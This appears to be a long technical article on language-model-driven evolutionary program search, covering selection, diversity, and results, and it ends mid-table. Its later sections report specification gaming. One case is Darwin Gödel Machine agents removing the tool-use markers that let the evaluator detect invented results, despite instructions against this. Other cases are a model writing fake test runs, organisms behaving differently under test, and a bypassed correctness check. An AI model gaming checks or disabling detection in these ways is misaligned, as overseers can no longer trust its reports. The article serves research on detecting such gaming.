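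Two control experiments make it more likely that the models learned something useful about improving programs. When the reward was given for any properly formatted edit that changed something, the small model's average on the autocorrelation task was 1.6783, no better than without training. When training always began from the initial program instead of from evolved ones, the model did worse than an untrained model in the normal evolutionary loop. A model trained on circle packing also did better than the original on other tasks, though the researchers showed this for only one trained model.

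TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applies the same idea to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A run has 50 steps of 512 programs each and costs around $500, or about 2 cents per program.

Its main novelty is what it trains for. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. TTT-Discover favours the best results, as CodeEvolve does when it ranks prompts, and maximises

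$$\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best results. In the CodeEvolve example, the average favours ten packings of 2.55 over nine failures and one packing of 2.60 by a wide margin. The formula favours the single better packing once $\beta$ exceeds about 46. A very large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, so the system adjusts it automatically. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

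TTT-Discover's gains varied widely. On a competition task to speed up a calculation on an A100 graphics chip, the best human program took 4,531 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 2,198. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where lower is better, it reached 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. In a past programming contest, it beat the best human score by about 0.01%.

The researchers compared it with 25,600 independent samples from the same model, and with OpenEvolve at the same budget. The second comparison is hard to interpret because OpenEvolve's long prompts used up the model's context and cut off many responses. The researchers also report a clear improvement over ThetaEvolve with the same model and amount of computing, which suggests that the training objective and the choice of starting programs improve results beyond what training alone does.

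The $500 is more than the few dollars spent on a cheap frozen model for the easy autocorrelation problem, but it is a small price if the result is a program that halves the running time of a large system. Wang and colleagues recommend first running the search without training, to get a baseline and see the range of scores before setting the rewards.

### Whether models only recombine known code

*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* objects that models keep proposing human solutions, and this objection applies to all these methods. The simplest case is contamination, where the training data already contain the answer and the search merely retrieves it.

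Contamination is a worry when a search rediscovers a known result, as AlphaEvolve did on most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried. For the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, apart from trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one exactly outside a small part of the space and was fairly similar inside it. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, but the model may have been trained on it. They regard the result as a good example of finding deep structure, but a sceptic could reasonably call it recall with a small refinement.

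A result that beats every published one can't be a copy of a published answer. Good solutions to the same problem tend to look alike, so similarity doesn't prove copying. Wang and colleagues found a packing of 26 circles that looks very close to ShinkaEvolve's, but the model they used came out in May 2025, four months before ShinkaEvolve, so both searches had probably reached the same optimum. The robots in *Evolution through Large Models* are also evidence against pure recall, because the models' original training did not include that kind of task.

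New results can still be combinations of old techniques. The best circle-packing programs combine standard optimisers, sensible starting layouts and random restarts, all of which programmers have used for decades. Georgiev and colleagues, who ran experiments with AlphaEvolve and include the mathematician Terence Tao, think it excels where a result was within reach of current mathematics but nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight, and so they concede a good part of the objection.

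However, familiar steps can lead to an unfamiliar program. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program came from a chain of 15 mutations. Suppose the model had a 1% chance of writing each one when shown the program before it. Writing all 15 in one go would take around $100^{15}=10^{30}$ attempts, while finding them one at a time would take about 1,500. The model may therefore be extremely unlikely to write the final program on its own, even though no single step was that unlikely. This explanation fits ThetaEvolve's poor results when training always restarted from the initial program.

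The chain works only if the search keeps the program at every stage, so each step normally has to score reasonably well. Some ideas score badly until they are complete. Kravatskiy and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the source text of a paper describing an arrangement of 592 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and had it reproduce the arrangement. This took about 20 exchanges, and the unfinished versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. An evolutionary search would probably have dropped the idea long before it worked. Someone with an idea like this would do better to get a working version first, with or without a model's help, and use it as the starting program.

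## Choosing which programs survive

How quickly an evolutionary search drops an unfinished idea depends on its selection pressure, both in choosing parents and in choosing which programs to keep. Strong pressure concentrates the budget on the programs that are currently best.

### How fast the best program takes over

If a tournament draws $k$ candidates with replacement from a population of $N$, the single best one becomes the parent unless every draw misses it, so its chance is

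$$1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^k .$$

With $N=100$ programs, the best one wins a tournament about 2% of the time when $k=2$ and 6.8% when $k=7$, compared with 1% if selection ignored the scores. Tournament size matters even more for weak programs. A program from the bottom half can win only if all $k$ draws come from that half, which happens 25% of the time when $k=2$ and 0.8% when $k=7$.

Tournaments use only the ranking of the candidates. A rule that instead picked parents in proportion to their scores would be only 4% more likely to pick a packing that scores 2.636 on the 26-circle problem than one that scores 2.541.

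In 1991, David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb estimated how many generations copies of the best candidate need to fill the population. Let $q$ be the share of candidates that are not copies of the best. A tournament picks one of these only if all its draws do, so the share in the next generation is $q^k$. Starting from $q=1-1/N$ and repeating until less than one such candidate remains takes about

$$t\approx\frac{\ln N+\ln\ln N}{\ln k}$$

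generations. For $N=100$, that is about 9 generations with $k=2$ and 3 with $k=7$. A population of 10,000 would last only about eight generations longer with $k=2$, so a large population by itself gives little protection.

The estimate assumes that each generation consists of exact copies of tournament winners, and that every program gets its expected number of copies. In practice, the best program can disappear by chance. If 100 tournaments of two fill the next generation, there is a 13% chance that it wins none of them, which is why many systems always keep a copy of it. With variation, a family of related programs takes over rather than exact copies of one program. Systems such as EvoX that never delete a program can't fill up with copies, but one family can still supply nearly all the parents.

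### Stuck at 2.541

A quick takeover does no harm if the best program can lead to a better one. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which compares several open systems, reports a case where the best program apparently could not. OpenEvolve ran three times on the 26 circles with Gemini 3 Pro, for 100 iterations each, and every run ended at 2.541, as did its best run with GPT-5. This is the score of a five-by-five grid with one extra circle. That arrangement is hard to improve with small edits because moving or enlarging a circle in the grid usually causes an overlap.

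Weaker selection would have used more of the 100 iterations on other layouts, many of which would not have led to better programs. Most methods of keeping a population diverse are meant to avoid this waste by protecting only some of the weaker programs.

### Islands

Islands confine a takeover. A program that dominates one island has no effect on the others until the search moves programs between them.

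FunSearch chooses which programs survive by resetting islands. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the lower-ranked half. It then restarts each emptied island with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to small experiments, where the promising ones run for longer.

A reset selects among whole islands. With ten islands, all the programs after the first reset descend from at most five of the original islands, and later resets can only reduce that number. Islands therefore slow the loss of variety but don't prevent it. The time between resets is set in hours, so a search on slower computers produces fewer programs by which to judge each island.

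AdaEvolve arranges its islands in a ring. Each island periodically copies its best programs to the next, and the search adds another island when all the existing ones have stalled.

Adding islands can make results worse when the budget is fixed. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a system that tries to reconstruct code from examples of its inputs and outputs. Its average success rate peaked at 64.6% with three islands and fell with four, possibly because each island then had too few iterations to refine its programs. A single island did surprisingly well on algorithm tasks, at 74.3%, but did poorly on the most basic category.

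Islands can also start with different programs. In *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies programs from earlier runs, and the system groups them by code similarity and gives each island one group. It then replaces up to 30% of each group with strong programs from the other groups, but always keeps the group's own top 10%.

### How FunSearch picks a program within an island

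FunSearch puts programs in the same cluster if they have the same score on every input. In the cap set problem, for example, programs in the same cluster produce sets of the same size for every $n$ tested. To choose a parent, FunSearch first picks a cluster and then a program within it. If 500 programs on an island differ only cosmetically, they share a single cluster's chance of being picked.

The probability of picking cluster $i$, whose average score is $s_i$, is

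$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod L}{L}\right).$$

A lower temperature $T$ makes selection favour high-scoring programs more strongly. The temperature starts at $T_0$ and falls as the number of programs on the island, $n$, grows. It resets to $T_0$ after every $L$ programs, so the search regularly returns to weaker programs.

*An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar search that rediscovered a formula from auction theory. The search used ten islands, hourly resets, and a temperature that fell steadily from 0.1 towards zero over 30,000 programs. At a temperature of 0.1, a cluster that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent as one that scores 0.8. The ratio rises to 7.4 after 15,000 programs and to about 22,000 after 27,000.

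These ratios depend on the scale of the score. If the score were the size of a cap set, one extra vector would give a cluster the 22,000-fold advantage from the start, and the search would almost always pick the best cluster. Anyone who reuses another project's temperature should first check that the scores have a similar range.

FunSearch favours shorter programs within a cluster. Since all programs in a cluster have the same scores, this works like the tie-break on size in genetic programming.

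### Keeping different kinds of program

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides candidates into cells according to what they do and keeps the best candidate in each cell. For circle packings, the cells could depend on the radius of the largest circle. The five-by-five grid has a largest radius of 0.1, and a four-by-four grid with small circles in the gaps has a largest radius of 0.125, so they would belong to different cells. Both would survive, although the second scores only 2.497. A new packing in the second cell would have to beat that score rather than the best score overall.

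The user has to choose features that matter. If the cells depended on code length, an archive could fill up with padded versions of one program. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten ranges for each of three features make 1,000 cells, far too many for a search limited to 100 programs.

Liu and colleagues compared several fixed strategies on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Methods that kept refining a few top candidates did best, and MAP-Elites did worse. This is only one problem with a small budget, but it shows that maintaining diversity can hurt results more than it helps.

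Novelty search ignores the score when it picks parents and instead selects for new behaviour, as *T-GADE* (2026) describes it. A common measure of novelty is the average distance between a candidate's behaviour and the most similar behaviours seen so far. Novelty search suits problems where the score is misleading, such as a maze in which the corridor that leads most directly towards the exit is a dead end. But new behaviours usually far outnumber useful ones, so the search can use up its budget on useless programs.

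To choose each parent, lexicase selection first puts the test cases in a random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, then those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one remains. If several remain after the last case, it picks one of them at random.

| Candidate | Cases it passes | Chance under lexicase | Chance in a tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|
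| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 56% |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0% | 33% |
| C | 4 | 25% | 11% |

Candidate C has the lowest total but is the only one that passes case 4, so it wins whenever that case comes first. B passes twice as many cases as C, but A passes every case that B does, so B never becomes a parent. This makes lexicase useful when a good program has to combine abilities that first appear in different candidates. FunSearch also clusters programs by their scores on each input, but it chooses among the clusters by average score, so it helps a specialist like C much less.

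Before evaluating a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares its code with the programs already on the island and filters out near-duplicates. This filter can miss programs that are written differently but do the same thing. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) describes BehaveSim, a system that compares what programs do step by step as they run. This should identify real differences better, but it saves less computing because the search has to run a program before comparing it.

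### Selection before any program has a score

In genetic programming, selection happens mainly in the population, but with a language model it also happens in the model and the prompt. *DEI* (2026) notes that a model trained mostly on Python tutorials will tend to produce different program structures from one trained on competition code. The programs in the prompt also make the model's proposals more like them, and the database is more likely to supply high-scoring programs for the prompt. At the end, the user keeps one winning program.

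These preferences can reinforce one another. Suppose 90 of every 100 programs a model writes are greedy methods, which always take the best-looking next step. Even if the other ten are equally good on average, the highest scorer among the 100 will be a greedy method nine times out of ten, just because there are more of them. The search will then tend to put greedy methods in the next prompt, and the model will write even more of them. If the search instead picks two programs at random from the database for each prompt, only 19% of prompts will contain a program that isn't greedy.

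High scores in such a search are therefore weak evidence that the dominant approach is the best, because it may just have had the most attempts. Sending some requests to a different model, as AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve do, is one way to get more attempts at other approaches.

### Variety lost without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to measure a language model's own tendency to repeat itself. They had the model change a program, accepted any valid result, and had the model change that result in turn, for 300 steps. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small programming language with conditions, loops and sequences.

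The researchers counted the different programs and the different structures in each chain. Two programs had the same structure if they differed only in details such as turning left instead of right. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with ordinary subtree mutation.

| Source of changes | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
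| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The rows for the model are averages over 30 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, fast model. In a wider test of 50 prompts, the typical chain had only about ten structures. Many chains ended up alternating between the same two programs.

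In the takeover formula, selection causes the loss of variety, but these chains lost variety without any selection. Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect as intrinsic to mutation by a language model. That seems too strong, since one prompt produced as much variety as random mutation. They chose this prompt because it did best among the 50, but it kept doing well in 30 new chains, so its first result wasn't just luck. Good and bad prompts were often worded similarly, so it is hard to predict which will work.

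The number of programs and structures also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. These figures are less certain because each combination of model and prompt had only one chain.

More variety in this experiment also doesn't necessarily mean better programs. Random mutation easily produces new structures, but many of them are probably useless, and the researchers did not run the programs to find out. The model also received only the current program at each step, so it had no record of earlier programs to help it avoid repetition. Most real searches include several programs in the prompt. Still, the test needs only a few hundred short model calls and no evaluator, so it is a quick way to compare prompts before a long search.

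Searches with selection can also lose variety. *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026) found that ReEvo, which has the model write reflections on earlier programs, kept elaborating on a narrow set of good programs. Forcing the search to choose dissimilar parents improved all the systems tested, ReEvo the most.

*OR-Agent* (Liu, 2026) describes a worse outcome called "population ruin", in which a program that seems good takes over the population despite a hidden weakness, such as running close to the time limit. Its descendants then start to fail, and few other programs are left to replace them. A program that games the metric can spread in the same way, since selection depends only on its score.

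A language model tends to reduce variety when it repeatedly edits one program, but there is some evidence that it can add variety when it writes many different programs at the start. *EvoSpeak* (2025) compared plain genetic programming with a version in which a language model helped write the starting population. Across 30 runs in each of four settings, the version with the model kept a wider range of behaviour throughout. The prompts asked for a diverse set of programs, and the model could draw on programs from earlier work.

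Asking for several programs at once may also help during the search. Yang and colleagues point out that separate calls with similar prompts often return near-duplicates, because no call has access to what the others produced. TurboEvolve requests several distinct programs in one reply. Each island starts with five per call. If three calls in a row add nothing to the island's archive, the number rises by two, to a maximum of seven. If all three add something, it falls by two, to a minimum of one.

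### AdaEvolve adjusts how much it explores

A rule that works early in a search may not work later, so two systems from 2026 change their selection during the run. AdaEvolve does this with a formula. For each island, it keeps a running measure of recent gains,

$$G_t=\rho\,G_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,\delta_t^2 ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the new program's relative improvement on the island's best score, or zero if there is none, and $\rho$ sets how slowly old gains fade. It then explores with probability

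$$I_t=0.1+\frac{0.6}{1+\sqrt{G_t}} ,$$

leaving out a tiny constant. When it explores, it picks a parent at random, whatever its score, and prompts for a different approach. Otherwise it favours high scorers and prompts for refinements. An island that is improving should therefore refine more, and one that has stalled should explore more.

In practice, though, the published formula hardly changes how often an island explores. With no gains, the island explores 70% of the time. After a gain of 14.6%, one of the largest steps in the paper's signal-processing example, it still explores at least 62% of the time. The score would have to double repeatedly for the rate to fall to 40%. Unless the software scales the gains differently, AdaEvolve explores in about two thirds of its iterations for most of a run.

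In the paper's own test, the average score over three runs on the 26 circles was 2.629 with the adjustment and 2.591 without it. But the version without it explored a fixed 30% of the time, so the difference may come from exploring less. A version fixed at 65% would be a fairer comparison.

AdaEvolve also decides which island gets the next iteration. It measures each gain against the best score on any island, because a gain from 1 to 1.5 on a poor island would otherwise look more impressive than one from 100 to 110 on the best. It then picks the island with the highest value of

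$$\frac{R}{V}+\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}} ,$$

where $R/V$ is the island's recent average gain, $n$ is the number of iterations it has had and $t$ is the total for all islands. The second term favours islands that have had fewer turns, and it is usually much the larger of the two. With two islands and 100 iterations, an island with an average gain one percentage point higher would get only about 51 of the 100.

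The most useful part of AdaEvolve seems to be a step outside selection, used when every island stalls. A separate call to a language model analyses the problem and recent failures, then suggests a new approach for later prompts. One circle-packing run reached a score of 2.541 after seven iterations, then stalled. At iteration 15, this step suggested a standard numerical optimiser, and the next program scored 2.610. The run reached 2.636 by iteration 65. Removing the step lowered the average circle-packing score to 2.521. On both this task and the signal-processing task, that removal caused a larger drop than removing any other single part.

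AdaEvolve had the best average among the open systems on most of 13 mathematical and systems tasks, with either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, over three runs of 100 iterations per task. With Gemini, however, it averaged 0.593 on signal processing while GEPA averaged 0.617, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement on every problem is too strong. GEPA keeps a varied set of strong candidates and has a model reflect on their failures. On a further 172 programming problems, with GPT-5 and 50 model calls each, AdaEvolve's median score was 75.2 out of 100, compared with 56.4 for OpenEvolve.

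### EvoX rewrites its selection rule

In EvoX, the rule for choosing parents is itself a program that a language model can rewrite. The rule also chooses the other programs in the prompt and whether to ask for a small refinement, a larger redesign or any kind of change. EvoX begins by choosing programs at random. It checks progress after every window of $W$ programs, where $W$ is 10% of the budget, and gives the current rule the score

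$$J=\frac{(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt W} ,$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best scores before and after the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a higher starting point, which are usually harder to get. If the best score has barely risen, GPT-5 writes a new rule based on earlier rules, their scores and statistics about the population. The population itself carries over.

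Liu and colleagues describe an EvoX run on the signal-processing task, which is to write a filter that removes noise without smoothing away real changes or reacting too late. Random selection stalled. A rule that only refined the best program also stalled, because that program was a simple moving average. At iteration 40, EvoX switched to a rule that combined programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter and a faster one. This produced the run's largest gain, 0.119. A later rule that favoured neglected programs and larger changes added 0.056, and a final period of small refinements added 0.022.

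A window of ten programs is a short trial for a rule. If a good rule has a 5% chance of a breakthrough with each program, 60% of the time it will go a whole window without one, and EvoX will replace it. The old rule stays in the database, so a later rule can still build on it. Because the population carries over, a rule can also get credit for a breakthrough that built on programs found under an earlier rule.

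Liu and colleagues tested EvoX with the same two models, mostly with 100 iterations and three runs per task. With GPT-5, it had the best average among the open systems on 11 of 14 mathematical and systems tasks, and with Gemini it had the best or joint best average on 12. The GPT-5 win on signal processing is doubtful because the paper lists EvoX's average as 0.711 in one table and 0.658 in another, and the lower figure is below GEPA's 0.689.

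On the 172 programming problems, EvoX's median was 75.5, almost the same as AdaEvolve's. On the Heilbronn triangle problem with GPT-5, EvoX passed a score of 0.031 for less than $1 in model calls, while ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40. GEPA also needed less than $1, but it stopped improving at 0.0323, while EvoX reached 0.0339. The advantage of adapting the rule varies by task. With one of the models, choosing programs at random throughout gave a better average than EvoX on two of the systems tasks.

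## How programs score well without solving the task

Selection depends on the evaluator's scores, so it favours a program that games the metric as strongly as one that solves the task. Gaming the metric requires no intention to deceive; random edits produced many of the best-documented cases.

### A check with gaps in it

Suppose a task asks for a function $f$ that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the score rises as the average of $f$ falls. (A real task would add other conditions, because otherwise the answer would be $f=0$.) The evaluator can't test infinitely many points, so it tests 101 of them, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It rejects any function that falls below zero at one of these points by more than rounding error.

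Now take

$$f(x)=-\sin^2(100\pi x).$$

At each test point $x=k/100$, the sine is $\sin(k\pi)=0$, so the function passes. Between the test points it is negative everywhere, and at $x=0.005$ it equals $-\sin^2(\pi/2)=-1$. Its average is −1/2, but a valid function is never negative, so its average can't be below 0. The invalid function therefore scores better than every valid one. Multiplying it by 1,000 lowers the average to −500 and it still passes, so the score has no upper limit.

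A grid ten times finer includes the point 0.005 and rejects this function, but it accepts $-\sin^2(1000\pi x)$.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited, among other things, evaluators that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when it had to hold everywhere.

This can happen even if nobody thinks of the sine formula. In search mode, each candidate is an optimisation method that may try millions of objects. If an ordinary optimiser can improve the score by lowering the function between the test points, it will do so, even if the code was written to solve the real task.

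### Rare flaws in large searches

The formula for the chance of finding a good program also gives the chance of hitting a flaw. If one proposal in 2,000 happens to exploit the flaw, the chance that $N$ independent proposals include at least one such program is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1{2000}\right)^N .$$

| Proposals | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

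A user who tests the evaluator on 100 programs before the search will therefore probably see nothing wrong. A search the size of FunSearch's, with a million samples, would produce 500 hits on average.

One hit can be enough, because the program can then take over the population within a few generations. In an LLM-driven search, it can also influence new programs through the prompts. The rate of one in 2,000 therefore applies only until the first hit.

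Real solutions may turn up too, but often later. If one proposal in 10,000 is a real breakthrough and one in 2,000 exploits the flaw, the search will find an exploit first five times out of six. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. In one of their examples, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots got there by spinning. Spinning was a valid solution, and a huge share of the possible settings produced it, while the textbook way of steering needed a delicate balance. A search tends to find the most common kind of high-scoring program, and sometimes that kind is invalid.

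### Repairs that passed the tests

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 such stories from 90 submissions by researchers who work on evolutionary search. They picked the stories for being surprising, so readers can learn a lot from them about how gaming happens but almost nothing about how often it does.

In one story about GenProg, a system that repairs bugs by evolving small edits, the faulty program sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The evaluator checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The tests did not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, probably because a human programmer would have known to keep them.

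In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at the same time, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and without the files the test gave every program full marks. This is worse than an ordinary loophole because one program's behaviour made the scores of all the others meaningless.

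A third project limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none. In all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. An organism that performed certain tasks could run faster and so make more copies. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to block the mutations that sped up copying. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

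Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The test had deleted every fast organism that behaved the same way in both environments, so the only fast ones left were those that behaved differently under test.

He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of appearing slow during the test, and can copy quickly afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

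### Other flaws that evolution exposed

The next table gives four more of the cases from Lehman and colleagues.

| What the score measured | What evolved | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature's average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | They let each creature settle before measuring |
| The greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, as a measure of jumping | A tall tower that stood still | They measured the block that started lowest instead, and creatures then evolved to flip their feet into the air |
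| Whether a neural network learned which objects were food and which were poison | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison alternated | They randomised the order |
| The energy of an arrangement of carbon atoms, with lower energy better | All the atoms at a single point | They corrected the energy model, and the next results broke a different law of physics |

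In two of the four cases, another exploit appeared after the first correction. Whoever fixes one loophole has usually seen only that one, and the next search again favors programs that exploit any flaw in the corrected evaluator.

High scores that come too easily are often the first sign that programs are not solving the task. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a ship. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. These solutions applied forces so large that the simulator could no longer store the number, which rolled over to zero. As a result, the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

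### An oscillator that was a radio

Physical evaluators have loopholes too. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for an electronic oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. The evolutionary algorithm chose how to connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and a computer measured the output of each real circuit.

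Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell therefore added credit for a strong output signal, even if the signal was noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits had high scores but did not oscillate steadily. An oscilloscope showed a weak output with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough for that long to score well.

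The loophole came from the partial credit that had made the search possible. Cramer's search for multiplication programs also needed partial credit, as do many other searches. But a program can complete any intermediate step that earns credit without ever reaching the goal.

Even some of the real oscillators worked only under conditions that the laboratory happened to provide. They stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

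### Loopholes in LLM-driven searches

AlphaEvolve also found loopholes other than gaps between test points. Some of the evaluators that Georgiev and colleagues used sent questions to cheap language models, and AlphaEvolve could exploit their unreliable answers. The search also sometimes moved toward trivial solutions, which met the stated conditions but were of no interest. Georgiev and colleagues responded by designing better evaluators, which they consider critical to the quality of the results.

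A leak can also come from the information that a program receives. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a measure of complexity that shows that a geometric procedure is making progress. The procedure simplifies a complicated point on a surface or similar object in repeated steps. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that relied on signals of elapsed time, such as the number of new pieces the procedure had created so far. Such a function changes as the procedure runs, whether or not the point is getting simpler. Some apparently perfect scores also came from weak tests or faults in the scoring.

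The best-known commercial case is the AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025 by Sakana AI, which later released ShinkaEvolve. It used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for Nvidia's graphics chips. Each program's score was its speed, provided its output matched that of a trusted slower version. Sakana claimed that many programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code.

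Other programmers soon tried the published code and found that one program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged the mistake within days. It explained that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a program avoid the correctness check. It also reported that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark. The company strengthened its evaluation code and said it would revise its results.

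Tasks that reward speed are especially easy to exploit, because the fastest possible program does no work. Only the correctness check rejects such programs, so any gap in it allows a very large gain in score.

When a language model does the scoring, a program can also raise its score through its wording. Julien Pourcel and colleagues (2024) described a system in which a language model writes programming puzzles and a model labels each one with the skills it requires. The search uses these labels to collect a varied set of puzzles. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system to raise their apparent performance. The labelling model reads the puzzle's text, so changing the text can change the label even if the puzzle still requires the same skills, and the collection could then look more varied than it is.

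### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the most closely documented case, the evolving programs were coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved that code and left the model's weights frozen. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

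The search began with one simple agent. At each step, the search picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent read the records of its tests, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. Each new agent first attempted ten programming tasks. Those that could still edit code joined the archive and went on to a larger set of tasks. Since changing an agent is a programming task, Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents that were better at programming would also be better at improving themselves.

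After 80 steps, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could, for example, view and replace selected parts of a file, or make several attempts and choose the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

These gains were probably mostly real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. A trick that worked only on one benchmark's tests would not have helped on the other. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, and the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5%.

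The gaming happened in a separate run with a different score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in these agents, sometimes wrote what looked like a test run and its results without running anything. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that prevented this. Their code inserted special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the evaluator counted that as an invented tool use. The best possible score was 2.

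One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, partly by removing invented results from the output. After only two rounds of changes, another reached 2.0 by removing the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The evaluator then had nothing to detect, but the model could still invent results.

The evaluator relied on evidence that the candidate produced with code it could edit. Zhang and colleagues could see exactly what had happened because the archive records every change. They had hidden the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified themselves, but this did not prevent gaming in this case. They report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, but they don't give rates.

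In that system, the agents could not change how the search chose parents or kept its archive. A later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which gives a program more ways it might affect its own score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their descendants perform as a group. That measure is unlikely to help against gaming by itself, because descendants can inherit an exploit.

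### Whether language models make gaming more common

Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 cases from across machine learning, argue that language models can "supercharge" the old failures. One reason to expect this is that once a model has detected a weakness, it can make several edits at once to exploit it, just as it can fix several related bugs together. Models are also trained on a lot of test code, so they may be able to detect weak tests.

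But there are also reasons to expect less gaming from language models than from random edits. A user can tell a model what the score is for and which shortcuts don't count. Most code in a model's training data is a real attempt to do something, so a model may also be less likely to propose a sorting program that returns an empty list. The agent that removed the markers did break an explicit instruction, but we can't tell from that case how often instructions work, since nobody reports the cases in which a model followed them and left a loophole alone.

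In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) present Vesper, a system in which coding agents write new programs and a separate model reviews each one, flagging any that exploit the evaluator. They tested it on the 26-circle problem with a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model, running each setting twice. In some settings, the agents could also look through a database of earlier attempts.

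| Model | Database of earlier attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
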